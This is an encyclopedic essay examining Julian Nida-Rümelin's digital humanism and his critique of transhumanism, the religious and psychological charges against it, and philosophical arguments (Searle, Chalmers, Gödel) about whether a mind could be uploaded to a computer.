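# Julian Nida-Rümelin's critique of transhumanism, mind uploading and posthumanist visions

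## Nida-Rümelin's humanism and the projects he opposes

Julian Nida-Rümelin (born 1954) is a German philosopher and a critic of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their natural limits. He does not oppose digital technology itself, but he rejects the hope that machines will free people from ageing, death and the other basic conditions of human life. He also rejects the view, often held alongside this hope, that thinking is a kind of computing. His own position, which he calls digital humanism, is that digital technology should extend human reason and responsibility, and that nobody should mistake it for a mind.

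Nida-Rümelin is professor emeritus of philosophy and political theory at LMU Munich and was minister of state for culture in Gerhard Schröder's first cabinet until 2002. According to *Julian Nida-Rümelin*, a profile by the Münchner Kammerspiele theatre, he was vice-chair of the German Ethics Council from 2020 to 2024, has directed the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) since 2018, and has been founding rector of the Humanistic University Berlin since October 2022. HeiCAD, the artificial intelligence centre of the university in Düsseldorf, still lists the last two positions in its announcement of a 2026 keynote.

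The main text of the critique is Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's *Digital Humanism* (2022), which first came out in German in 2018 and won the Bruno Kreisky prize for the best political book of that year. Nathalie Weidenfeld, his co-author and wife, is a film theorist, and in many chapters they start from a science fiction film and argue with its characters. The book is easy to read as a result, but the views it opposes are often those of a fictional machine or are not attributed to anyone. Nida-Rümelin lays the more technical groundwork in other books, including *Humanistische Reflexionen* (2016), where he works out the idea of authorship, and *A Theory of Practical Reason* (German 2020, English 2023). *Was kann und darf künstliche Intelligenz?* (2023), also written in German with Weidenfeld, is an edition of *Digital Humanism* expanded with chapters on ChatGPT and the metaverse.

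### Reasons, deliberation and authorship

Nida-Rümelin's humanism starts from the claim that reasons can affect human beings, which he makes in *What is digital humanism*, an article for the bidt. Humans share fear, joy, pleasure and pain with many other species, but in his view their ability to deliberate sets them apart. Reasons bear on people's beliefs, actions and emotional attitudes. Admiring someone, for example, partly means believing that this person has achieved something or has been especially helpful.

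Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that deliberation is open. When people weigh reasons for and against an action, the result must not be settled before they begin. If someone could predict every action before the agent had deliberated, there would be no actions, only behaviour like that of birds picking up grain. Adding chance does not supply deliberation. A machine that runs on probabilities may surprise its makers, but the surprise comes from randomness.

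For Nida-Rümelin, authorship is the capacity to shape one's own life by weighing reasons and acting on them. The author of a life chooses its ends as well as the means to them. Nida-Rümelin draws on Aristotle, for whom virtues come from habit and education but also express a person's decisions. He contrasts the author of a life with the opportunist, who adjusts every wish to whatever meets the least resistance and in the extreme case is wholly determined by outside circumstances. Responsibility depends on authorship, because praise and blame make sense only for someone who could weigh reasons and act on the outcome.

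Since each person is the author of only one life, it also follows ethically that nobody may add up gains and losses across lives as if they all belonged to one person. The authors take this point from John Rawls, who objected that utilitarianism ignores the "separateness of persons". In their example, doctors must do everything to save a badly injured motorcyclist, even if his death would supply organs that could save several other patients.

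The argument depends mostly on the claim that deliberation is open, which is also the easiest part to dispute. Most philosophers who write on free will today are compatibilists, who hold that freedom can exist even if earlier causes determine everything that happens. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge that this is the dominant view but object that it clashes with our image of ourselves as free agents. They also use Karl Popper's argument that if everything were predictable, future knowledge would be too. But whoever predicted it would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge.

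A compatibilist can reply to both Popper's argument and the appeal to our self-image. Popper's argument shows at most that nobody could forecast every discovery, and a process can be determined even if nobody can forecast it. Even in a determined world, a person who deliberates does not know the result beforehand, and the result depends on the deliberation. The appeal to self-image shows how much people would have to give up if they came to see their choices as the output of an algorithm, but not that they would be wrong to see them that way. Much of the case against transhumanism could probably rest on the weaker premise that people act for reasons and are responsible for what they do, which many compatibilists accept.

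### Animism and mechanism

In the bidt article, Nida-Rümelin names two errors that threaten this picture of the human being. The first is animism, the attribution of a soul to inanimate things, as when people treat ChatGPT as if it understood their questions and gave them benevolent advice. He also sees animism in the Australian science agency CSIRO's aim of making technology "empathetic". The second is mechanism, the reverse error, in which people see themselves as digital machines, as "neural" networks made of flesh. He thinks animism easily leads to mechanism. Someone who attributes a human mind to a machine is not far from concluding that the human mind is itself just a machine, which leaves no room for open deliberation or personal responsibility.

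*Digital Humanism* uses an insurance case to illustrate the problem of responsibility. A customer agreed on a plain liability policy, but an employee misunderstood and entered one with extra cover. The company's software then debited the account, sent notices for weeks and finally threatened legal action, although nobody at the company disagreed with the customer. This ended only when a phone call reached a real person. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld note that the letters gave the impression of a decision-maker when there was none, though an animist would be tempted to say that the system had decided. In their view, the customer is left at the mercy of a network for which nobody is responsible.

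The authors illustrate mechanism with an example from neuroscience. A scan shows which region of the brain receives more blood when someone decides to drink a cup of coffee, and some researchers conclude that the brain, rather than the person, made the decision. The authors call this a fallacy, since brain activity that accompanies a decision need not be its cause. They are right that correlation alone cannot settle the matter. But defenders of mechanism need not rely on scans, and the wider dispute about minds and computers depends on other arguments.

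In a single sentence, the Parmenides Foundation's *Parmenides Center for Digital Humanism* rejects "transhumanist utopias", the new animism and the idea of humans as gods who create individuals. The abstract of Nida-Rümelin's keynote for HeiCAD states that the ideology accompanying digitalization weakens human agency, while old fantasies of human omnipotence return as transhumanism. The abstract does not explain this apparent contradiction, but mechanism offers a plausible link. If a person is a machine, an engineer can in principle repair, extend or replace that person, so a low view of human agency leads to a very high view of what engineering can do.

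### The movements and their terms

The word "posthumanism" covers quite different things, and the critique makes sense only if the reader keeps them apart.

Puzio's *Über-Menschen* (2022), a study of the transhumanist view of the human being, describes **transhumanism** as a philosophical and technological movement that aims to transform being human fundamentally through technology. According to Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, it has think tanks in several countries and small political parties from the United States to Korea. Lecture slides by the technology assessment researcher Armin Grunwald (2018) list among its visions a slowing or even an end of ageing, with a lifespan of 250 years within the next few decades. Many of the means are forms of enhancement, the use of drugs, genes, implants or devices to raise human abilities above their usual level. A person can favour some enhancements without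 being a transhumanist.

**Technological posthumanism** expects or hopes that artificial or radically altered beings will succeed humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, which inherit its place. Krüger (2021), in *The Singularity is near!*, counts Moravec among the key posthumanist authors, together with Marvin Minsky, Frank Tipler and Ray Kurzweil. According to the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Digitale Aufrüstung*, technology was once seen as a means to make human life easier, but now some people fear, and others hope, that it will replace human beings. In practice, the line between technological posthumanism and transhumanism is blurred, and the same authors are associated with both.

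**Critical posthumanism** is a current in the humanities that disputes the special standing humanism gives to human beings. Rosi Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) attacks the idea of "Man" as the measure of all things. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher who defends transhumanism, sharply distinguishes it from critical posthumanism (Sorgner 2023) and insists that the two have separate intellectual histories. A critical posthumanist need not want implants or a longer life. Nida-Rümelin's humanism also conflicts with critical posthumanism, because it gives deliberating beings a special position, but the arguments against immortality and machine bodies in *Digital Humanism* do not apply to this current.

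**Mind uploading** is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Grunwald gives the example of storing the contents of consciousness on a hard disk. In their chapter on transhumanism, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss a different proposal, that of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an American non-profit organization that offers to preserve the brain after death so that its owner might live again, decades or centuries later, in a cloned body or a machine. This would keep the brain itself and give it a new body, whereas uploading would need only the information in the brain.

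### Kurzweil's programme

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has combined most of these hopes into one programme. The publisher's summary of Brinzanik and Hülswitt's *Werden wir ewig leben?*, a book of conversations about the future of humans and technology, outlines it as a future in which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence in every field, people merge with intelligent technology, and genetic engineering and nanomedicine fight disease and ageing.

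Kurzweil is unusual in giving dates for these developments. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he repeats his long-standing forecast that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expects the singularity in 2045, when people who have merged with artificial intelligence will have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold. He extrapolates from the computing power that a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for many decades. He expects this growth to continue and to advance other technologies, including medicine.

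Kurzweil expects the merger to begin in the 2030s. Microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's thinking would then grow until it far exceeded the biological part. Kurzweil also expects that technology will be able to copy the information that makes up someone's memories and personality. This rests on the view that a person is fundamentally a pattern of information, which can continue even if the material that carries it changes. Merging would change one living person step by step, whereas a copy could exist alongside the original, so an objection to copying may not apply to merging.

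Nida-Rümelin does not direct his criticism of this programme at Kurzweil by name. The reference list of *Digital Humanism* has two books by Moravec and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but nothing by Kurzweil. The chapter on transhumanism mentions Alcor and, in a footnote, Elon Musk's brain-chip company Neuralink, but not Kurzweil. The bidt article and the keynote abstract do not name him either. Even Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, appears in the book's introduction only as someone who warns that robots may turn against humanity. Kurzweil can still represent the position under attack, since he holds it in its most complete form.

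### From improving the human to overcoming it

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call their target "Silicon Valley ideology", a label they admit is somewhat simplistic. They mean the belief that digital technology will perfect the world and finally replace the imperfect human. Its values, they say, include transparency, predictability and economic success, and its central figure is an artificial intelligence that improves itself and makes no errors. They trace the ideology to a Puritan hope of salvation. The HeiCAD abstract describes it in more political terms, as a mixture of faith in a pure global market and the Nietzschean vision of the superhuman.

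Their central claim is that this ideology begins with a humanist impulse, the wish to improve human life. Its adherents then start to treat the conditions of human life as defects, and in the end they want to leave the human being behind. At that point, humanism has become transhumanism. The authors want to keep the wish to improve human life without taking that last step. They write that humanists welcome new technologies and aim to improve the conditions of authorship "within the limits of the conditio humana", the basic conditions of human life such as having a body, being limited and being mortal.

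This describes some people's hopes convincingly, and it closely fits Kurzweil's programme, which starts with curing disease and ends with a mostly artificial mind. It is less clear that the wish to improve has to end there. Sorgner presents transhumanism as the view that technical innovation is the decisive means of raising people's quality of life, and he looks for technical answers compatible with liberal democracy. In the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Transhumanismus und liberale Demokratie* (2026), the political theorist Dirk Lüddecke argues that transhumanism is incompatible with liberal democracy because it has no concept of personal dignity or of the responsible citizen. His criticism is close to Nida-Rümelin's, though his grounds are political.

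The authors accept a good deal of improvement. They compare implants with glasses and hearing aids, and they call it an undeniable benefit that paralysed people might walk again with a robotic body. But a paralysed person who walks this way has also escaped a limit set by nature. The diagnosis therefore needs a way to distinguish the limits people may remove from those that are essential to being human, and the appeal to the conditio humana does not yet provide one.

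## The charge that transhumanism is a secular religion of salvation

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that the wish to leave the human condition behind is partly an old religious hope in technical form. In their chapter on transhumanism, they add a psychological explanation and call the wish for immortality childish. Neither explanation shows that the technology would fail, so their value as criticism depends on what else a critic can prove with them.

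### From the Puritans to Silicon Valley

In the book's introduction, the authors trace Silicon Valley ideology to the American Puritans, strict Protestants who hoped for a world of pure and righteous people. The digital counterpart of this purity is the error-free machine. Software engineers take the place of God as its creator and see themselves as part of a movement building "a digital paradise on earth". In the afterword, the authors add that Silicon Valley presents the digital revolution as the answer to economic, social and even spiritual problems. They call this a "technological millenarianism" that "perverts Christian eschatology".

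Eschatology is the doctrine of the last things: death, judgement, the end of the world and salvation. Millenarianism is the expectation that Christ will reign on earth for a thousand years, as foretold in Revelation 20. In *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger (2019) supplies the history that the authors only hint at. Early Protestant theologians such as Johann Heinrich Alsted placed the thousand years in humanity's future, and Puritans came to regard scientific progress as a condition for the millennium. In the late nineteenth century the American clergyman Josiah Strong took his country's economic and political success as a sign that the millennium would begin there. The link between American technology and the hope of salvation therefore long predates the computer.

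The Christian story of salvation includes a fall, a rescue, an end time and eternal life. Transhumanists have a counterpart for each, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld draw only some of these parallels. They are clearest about the rescue, describing a hope that digital technologies will free people from "the toils and limitations of their existence". They say little about the fall beyond pairing sin with error. Armin Grunwald is more explicit in his essay for Mitscherlich-Schönherr's volume *Das Gelingen der künstlichen Natürlichkeit* (2021). He writes that transhumanists see human beings as incurably defective, which in religious language means that they need redemption. The parallel is loose, because nobody is to blame for ageing in the way that Adam and Eve were to blame for disobeying God.

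The word "millenarianism" implies an end time, but the authors do not name an event. The obvious candidate is Kurzweil's singularity. In his article on the singularity, Krüger reports that posthumanist thinkers expect a superhuman computer intelligence to solve all of humanity's problems and also end the human era. *Digital Humanism* does discuss eternal life, in connection with the Alcor foundation, but compares it with Egyptian burial customs rather than Christian belief.

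### How well the comparison fits

Krüger considers "religion or not?" the wrong question, because the movement is too varied. The physicist Frank Tipler derives a kind of theology from physics, and Kurzweil expects new spiritual experiences from virtual existence, but Moravec, Bostrom and the transhumanist Max More see religion as an obstacle or even an enemy. Krüger prefers to ask what these writers do with religious ideas, which leads him to an older dispute about progress. The philosopher Karl Löwith and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann argued that modern belief in progress is the Christian idea of providence in secular form. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected that the two differ in structure. In eschatology an event breaks into history from outside and people depend on a grace they cannot earn, whereas believers in progress expect the future to grow out of the present through human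 effort.

By Blumenberg's test, transhumanism is mostly a theory of progress, since it expects engineers to do the rescuing. The singularity is harder to classify. People would build the superhuman intelligence but would then depend on a power they could neither understand nor control, which resembles relying on divine grace more than on human effort.

Krüger finds both positions too simple because they treat worldly progress and divine providence as incompatible. In England and America, many people believed in both. The chemist and theologian Joseph Priestley thought that worldly and religious progress belonged to one historical process, and that people should use their God-given abilities to advance it. Krüger concludes that transhumanism is not a religious philosophy, since its adherents appeal to technology to justify progress. But Kurzweil and Tipler reuse very old Christian patterns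 of thought. Both expect the universe to become a single thinking computer and equate this with the realization of God. Krüger's claim is more modest than the one in *Digital Humanism*, and he supports it better because he shows which writer adopted which idea.

In *Transzendenzmaschinen*, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that a secular age ever fully replaced a religious one. If he is right, technology has always involved religious concerns, and their presence in transhumanism is no scandal. He also points out that the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, considers religious and transhumanist views compatible. Coeckelbergh places the singularity in the tradition of apocalyptic thinking, but mind uploading reminds him of Platonism and Gnosticism, whose followers wanted to free the soul from the body. Mainstream Christianity teaches that the body will rise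 again, so the hope of living on as software may be closer to an ancient heresy than to the Christian eschatology it supposedly perverts.

In *Homo Novus* (2021), the theologian Oliver Dürr describes transhumanism as a rival of the Christian faith, a project of "self-redemption" through science, medicine and technology. The title is the Roman term for a politician who had no distinguished ancestors and rose by his own achievements. Dürr sees a similar pride in transhumanists, who want to achieve through technology what Christians hope to receive from God. He does not reject the hope that finite beings might escape suffering and death, but he disagrees with transhumanists about who can save them. He offers instead a Christian hope for the perfection of finite life.

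A Christian like Dürr can consistently call transhumanism a perversion of eschatology. This is harder for Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, because the word "perverts" suggests that the original doctrine was sound. They do not argue from Christian belief, and their psychological argument would also apply to the hope of resurrection.

### The wish not to die

Their example is Alcor's offer to preserve brains for a later revival. They argue that accepting one's limits, including one's mortality, is among the most elementary conditions of adulthood, and that people who hope for immortality refuse to accept their mortality. They therefore call the wish "regressive and narcissistic" because it returns to a childish stage and revolves around the self. The authors rely on Freud, who considered the idea of a double narcissistic and mentioned Egyptian sarcophagi, images of the dead that were meant to guarantee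 their immortality. The authors see a robot with a human brain as the modern version of such a double. They also use Freud against animism, which he traced to a child's wish for omnipotence and a refusal to grow up.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "accept". Accepting that one will die can mean believing it, and an adult who does not believe it is certainly deluded. It can also mean no longer objecting to it, and it is much less obvious that growing up requires this. A customer of Alcor can know that she will die, write her will and still pay for a small chance of revival, much as a patient with a fatal illness might try an experimental drug. The authors have a stronger case against someone who cannot bear the thought of ever ceasing to exist. They do say that the machine body is supposed to live forever, but a person can sign up with Alcor simply because she would like another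 fifty years.

Krüger's evidence fits the charge of narcissism better than the Alcor example does, because it concerns a far more self-important idea than wanting to live longer. He recalls the blows to human pride that Freud and later writers described: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descend from animals, and psychoanalysis showed that people are not fully in control of their own minds. The philosopher Günther Anders added the shame people feel before their own perfect machines. Krüger argues that posthumanists such as Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil offer to heal all these wounds, because in their story humanity creates the intelligence that saves the universe.

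He also sees the hope of immortality as part of a specifically American denial of death. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, observed that upper-middle-class Americans grew up as if every day were Christmas, while their parents anxiously kept them from noticing death. If Wiener was right, the denial is a habit of a whole social class, and calling individual transhumanists immature does not explain it well.

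Transhumanists can turn the diagnosis on their critics. FM-2030 (born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary) was an early leader of the movement, and Alcor preserved him after his death in 2000. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), he wrote that "Death is the ultimate indignity" and added, "Let us stop this self-deception." Dürr opens his first chapter with the passage. For FM-2030, people who talk of ageing gracefully and dying with dignity are only comforting themselves, and the one dignified response is to work on overcoming ageing and death.

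Psychology cannot settle this exchange. FM-2030 looks like a man in denial if death is unavoidable, but if medicine can one day prevent it, the people who accepted it gave up too early. The answer therefore depends on what is technically possible, a question the psychoanalytic argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also give a psychological reading of the idea that humans will die out. In the film *Ex Machina*, Nathan, an inventor who has built a seemingly conscious robot, predicts that artificial intelligences will one day look back on humans as humans now look at fossil skeletons in Africa. The authors interpret this as an expression of "masochistic fantasies about the extinction of Western civilization" rather than a realistic prophecy.

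Some people do fit this description. Grunwald writes of digital visionaries who rejoice at the end of humanity because humanity would then have fulfilled its evolutionary mission. But others who expect machines to surpass humans, such as Bostrom, fear it. Whether machines could displace humans does not depend on how anyone feels about the prospect. There is also reason to be wary of a kind of theory that explains the hope of living forever as self-love and the expectation of extinction as pleasure in suffering, since it could explain almost any view of the future.

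### What the origin of a belief can prove

The religious and psychological arguments both explain where a belief comes from, which does not determine whether it is true. Priestley believed that science served God's plan, but this did not make his experiments on oxygen less sound. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Freud called a belief an illusion if it comes from a wish, and added that an illusion need not be false.

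The authors concede much of this. They say Freud would have seen the film *Iron Man*, whose hero builds himself an armoured flying suit, as a typical fantasy of omnipotence, but they admit that such fantasies "have no doubt often fueled innovations". People dreamed of flying for thousands of years, and then engineers built aircraft. The car fulfilled a similar dream of unlimited mobility. Nuclear power is their example of a disappointment, since its supporters hoped for clean, unlimited energy and things turned out quite differently. The authors conclude that utopian expectations of technology have never come true but have often improved human life. By this reasoning, research on ageing will probably not bring immortality but might produce something useful.

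So neither argument refutes transhumanism, although both give a reason for suspicion. People easily believe what they badly want to be true, so others should check the evidence for such beliefs more strictly. Moravec, for example, argues that consciousness never ends. He relies on an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the universe constantly splits into many worlds, and infers that everyone will always find themselves in some world where they still exist. Krüger wonders why someone so certain of survival should worry about it so much. An outside observer could never check Moravec's claim, because in the observer's world the other person would be dead. Kurzweil's forecasts deserve less suspicion on this score because they give dates, so anyone can check whether they come true.

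The charge works best as a criticism of an attitude. Grunwald has no objection in principle to enhancements that adults freely consent to and can fit into their own lives. He objects when people reinterpret each improvement as a step towards a technical civilization that humanity has a mission to bring about, which makes enhancement a duty rather than a choice. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld recommend "an attitude of sobriety" instead. They regard digital technology as an instrument that can do good or harm, and they insist that it will not make life more humane by itself. This position does not depend on the claims about the Puritans.

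Grunwald also points out that technology has repeatedly had unintended consequences over the past two hundred years, such as climate change. He argues that anyone who promises redemption through more technology must explain how this pattern will end. Technology has never been perfect, because components wear out, systems fail and designers only partly achieve their goals. In his view, people drive technology according to their values and interests, and no hidden force moves it towards a goal. He is also unimpressed that computers outperform humans at some tasks, since people have always built machines to do this.

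These objections are stronger than the charge of secular religion because they apply to the promise wherever it came from. But they count mainly against the promise of a perfect world. A transhumanist who promises only a much longer life, or a working copy of one person's mind, can admit that all technology has faults and side effects. A critic then has to show what is wrong with that particular proposal.

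## Whether a mind could be moved into a computer

In their chapter on transhumanism, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss Alcor's preserved brains but not the copying of a mind into software. In *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, Žalec explains that such a copy should preserve everything essential, including memories and personality. Optimists expect it to preserve the person's identity too, he says. He considers mind uploading central to radical transhumanism. In *An interview with Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, Sorgner told Paić that it is not a key element of transhumanism as a whole. If it were, he argued, Julian Huxley, who coined the term "transhumanism", would not count as a transhumanist.

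Nida-Rümelin comes closest to a verdict on mind uploading in a 2023 interview for the bidt. Asked whether machines can take responsibility, he answered, "We do not create persons; machines are our tools." He was not talking about uploads, but a case against them follows from his philosophy of mind. An upload is a program running on a computer, and in his view programs simulate mental states without having them. A person does have mental states, so the upload is not the person.

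Suppose that a woman called Anna lets a clinic copy her brain. In one possible method, which García-Barranquero (2021) quotes from the philosopher David Chalmers, technicians freeze the brain, record its structure layer by layer, and run a model based on the recordings on a computer. When someone asks the program who it is, it answers "I am Anna", and it can describe her childhood. The transhumanist Martine Rothblatt would believe it, because she writes, in a passage that Landgrebe and Smith (2021) quote in *Unsterblichkeit 2.0*, that people who had become software would still be the same persons. On Nida-Rümelin's view, the program only produces the sentences that Anna would have produced.

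### Whether such a program could exist

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever build Anna's program. They regard thinking as a physical process in a complex system of brain and body. This system constantly creates new elements, depends on its surroundings and never reaches equilibrium. Exact mathematical models exist only for simpler systems, such as the planets orbiting the sun. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that it can never replace a living brain.

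This argument probably rules out too much. They count the earth's water cycle among the complex systems, yet meteorologists forecast rain with models that are useful without being exact. Anna's program would only need to behave as she might have, not predict what she would have done on a particular day, and nobody knows how exact a model this requires. Egginton, in *Consciousness can't be uploaded*, argues from Kant that nobody can copy a mind because nobody can truly know one. But people can copy what they do not understand, such as a text in a foreign language.

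Researchers are still very far from a case like Anna's. They mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986 and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain to a simulated body. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated an entire mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons, but they used data from many mice, so the result was not a copy of any one animal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram leaves out much that an upload would need, such as the chemical state of each connection.

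### Simulation and realization

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that digital processes simulating a mind would not be mental processes "even if that simulation were perfect". One of their reasons is that a mental state is more than a pattern of behaviour. A patient at the dentist can suppress every reaction and still be in pain, and an imaginary "super-Spartan" who never shows pain could be in pain too. If having feelings only meant behaving in certain ways, Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, would have feelings much like ours.

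This is a good argument against behaviourism, but a defender of uploading need not be a behaviourist. Many defenders are functionalists, who define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, including other inner states. De Gruyter's *Can We Cheat Death via Mind-Uploading?* describes the underlying assumption that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", an informational process that occurs wherever the right structures exist. Anna's program would reproduce her inner organization as well as her behaviour. Nida-Rümelin cites an article against behaviourism by the philosopher Ned Block in his essay *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*. But Block argues in that article that intelligence depends on how a system processes information internally, which an upload would preserve.

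Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld next argue from qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Thomas Nagel argued that someone could examine a bat's brain in great detail and still not know what it is like to be a bat. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves it and sees a blue sky, she learns something new. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that mental states are not identical with brain states or digital states.

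A bat has experiences, even though a brain scan does not reveal them. Similarly, a complete printout of Anna's program would leave open what, if anything, it is like to be that program. The argument gives no reason to treat computer chips differently from nerve cells. Chalmers, whom the authors cite here, also believes that qualia are more than physical facts, yet thinks a computer organized like a brain would be conscious.

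Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use John Searle's Chinese Room to look for a difference between brains and computers. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and receives questions in Chinese through a slot. She assembles answers by following a manual in her own language, and a Chinese speaker outside concludes that someone in the room understands Chinese. For Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, the room only simulates understanding. It has no intentions or expectations, and its symbols do not refer to anything for it.

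Critics of Searle's 1980 article proposed a case very like an upload, in which a program simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by replacing the manual with a system of water pipes, whose valves the person opens and closes in the pattern of those signals. He thought that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they would copy the form of the brain's activity without its power to produce a mind. Others answer that the system as a whole could understand Chinese, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands anything either. Searle's reply relies on the intuition that pipes cannot think, which may be unreliable because nobody has any experience of a system with billions of valves.

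Searle later argued that a computer does not even contain symbols. Some of its parts conduct electricity and others do not, and people interpret the resulting states as symbols. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call this argument "radical, simple, and true". If they are right, Anna's program exists only for those who interpret the machine. But the electrical states cause one another whether or not anyone interprets them, and functionalism requires only this causal pattern. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld add that physics can describe a computer completely and that syntax is not part of physics. They say that intentions are not part of physics either, yet they accept that brain processes realize human intentions or at least accompany them.

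### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends the functionalist view with a thought experiment in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Surgeons replace Anna's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons remain. Her behaviour stays the same throughout. Her experience might stop abruptly, but it is hard to believe that one neuron among billions could make such a difference. If it faded gradually instead, Anna would, halfway through, sincerely report a bright red while experiencing a dull pink, even though her reasoning was in perfect order. Chalmers finds this implausible too and concludes that her experience would continue.

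Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not discuss this argument in their chapters on consciousness and thinking. They could follow Searle, who accepted that consciousness might fade. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which they cite, he imagines a patient who goes blind during such an operation and hears her own voice report that she can see. Nida-Rümelin could also deny that the chips would preserve Anna's behaviour, because he thinks no algorithm can do everything a human mind does. This reply depends on his argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

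### Gödel's theorem and the limits of programs

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld define strong AI as the thesis that human thinking and computation do not differ in kind, and weak AI as the thesis that software can in principle simulate all human thinking, perceiving and deciding. Searle, who introduced the terms, used "weak AI" to mean only that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Mitscherlich-Schönherr reports on a German Ethics Council hearing about "strong" AI, meaning machines with the intelligent abilities of humans, which is close to what Nida-Rümelin calls weak AI. All the invited experts expected someone to build such machines, though none knew how.

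The argument from Gödel is directed at weak AI. By the modern form of his theorem, if a consistent formal system contains basic arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms, there is an arithmetical sentence that the system can neither prove nor refute. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "the system does not prove G". If the system is consistent, G is true.

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas, whom Nida-Rümelin cites, used this to argue that minds are not machines. Suppose that a program F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that Anna can prove. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G. But Anna can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so she can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to any program, so no program could match her.

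Hilary Putnam had already objected that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can also prove this conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, Anna would have to know that F is consistent. But F would describe her entire mathematical ability, and she has no way to check so large a system for contradictions. It may well contain some, since people make mistakes. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that Anna might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human can solve. Nida-Rümelin's essay does not answer these objections.

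Another difficulty is that an upload would imitate neurons rather than prove theorems from axioms. If a computer can calculate how Anna's neurons behave, the program will write whatever she would have written, including her mistakes. The physicist Roger Penrose saw this problem and proposed that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can calculate. Without such a process, it is unclear why an accurate simulation of Anna's brain should fail at mathematics. Nida-Rümelin cites Penrose but remains agnostic about his theory of consciousness.

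Nida-Rümelin also claims that mathematical proofs "to a large extent cannot be based on algorithms" and gives first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", as an example. This is a mistake, because a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one for every valid formula of first-order logic, though Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every formula, whether it is valid.

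Recent AI-written proofs make his claim even harder to defend. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. So algorithms can find proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades. This does not refute Gödel's theorem, which never ruled out any particular proof of this kind, or Lucas, who argued that every machine misses something, however much it can prove. Searle would say that the models found the proofs without understanding them.

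Nagl supports the authors with the Kantian argument that algorithms are heteronomous, meaning their rules come from outside. This describes a delivery robot better than Anna's program, which would start with Anna's own purposes.

### How much the authors rule out

In their afterword, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call the results of Gödel and other logicians a "conclusive refutation of the weak AI thesis". They are more cautious in the previous chapter, on the film *Blade Runner*, in which an artificial human named Roy develops compassion and saves the policeman who has been hunting him. They read this as a metaphor for people's ability to change, not as a forecast about machines. But they also discuss emergentism, the view that a lower level, such as physics, does not determine a higher one, such as life or the mind. They write that if emergentism is true, nobody can rule out that software-controlled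 systems will one day have mental states and even insight. They see no "principled argument" that only biological material can have a mind.

The two chapters are partly compatible. A dog has feelings but does no mathematics, so a program might have some mental states without matching all of human reasoning. Insight is harder to reconcile, because the argument from Gödel is that machines lack it. An emergentist could reply that insight might arise in a system whose parts follow an algorithm, just as it arises in a brain whose cells obey physical laws. But then Anna's program could have insight too, and Gödel's theorem would not count against uploading.

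The cautious view fits better with the authors' repeated remark that they are judging by the current state of technology. Klaus Staudacher, Nida-Rümelin's colleague at the bidt, similarly says in the 2023 interview that no machine will weigh reasons for us "at least as long as artificial intelligence is based on algorithms". On this view, there is no good evidence today that software has a mind, but that does not rule out a conscious upload.

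The authors also object to weak AI by asking how anyone could tell human and artificial intelligence apart if software could simulate every human ability. This objection conflicts with their own examples of the super-Spartan and the Chinese Room, which are meant to show that outward behaviour can be the same when the inner states differ.

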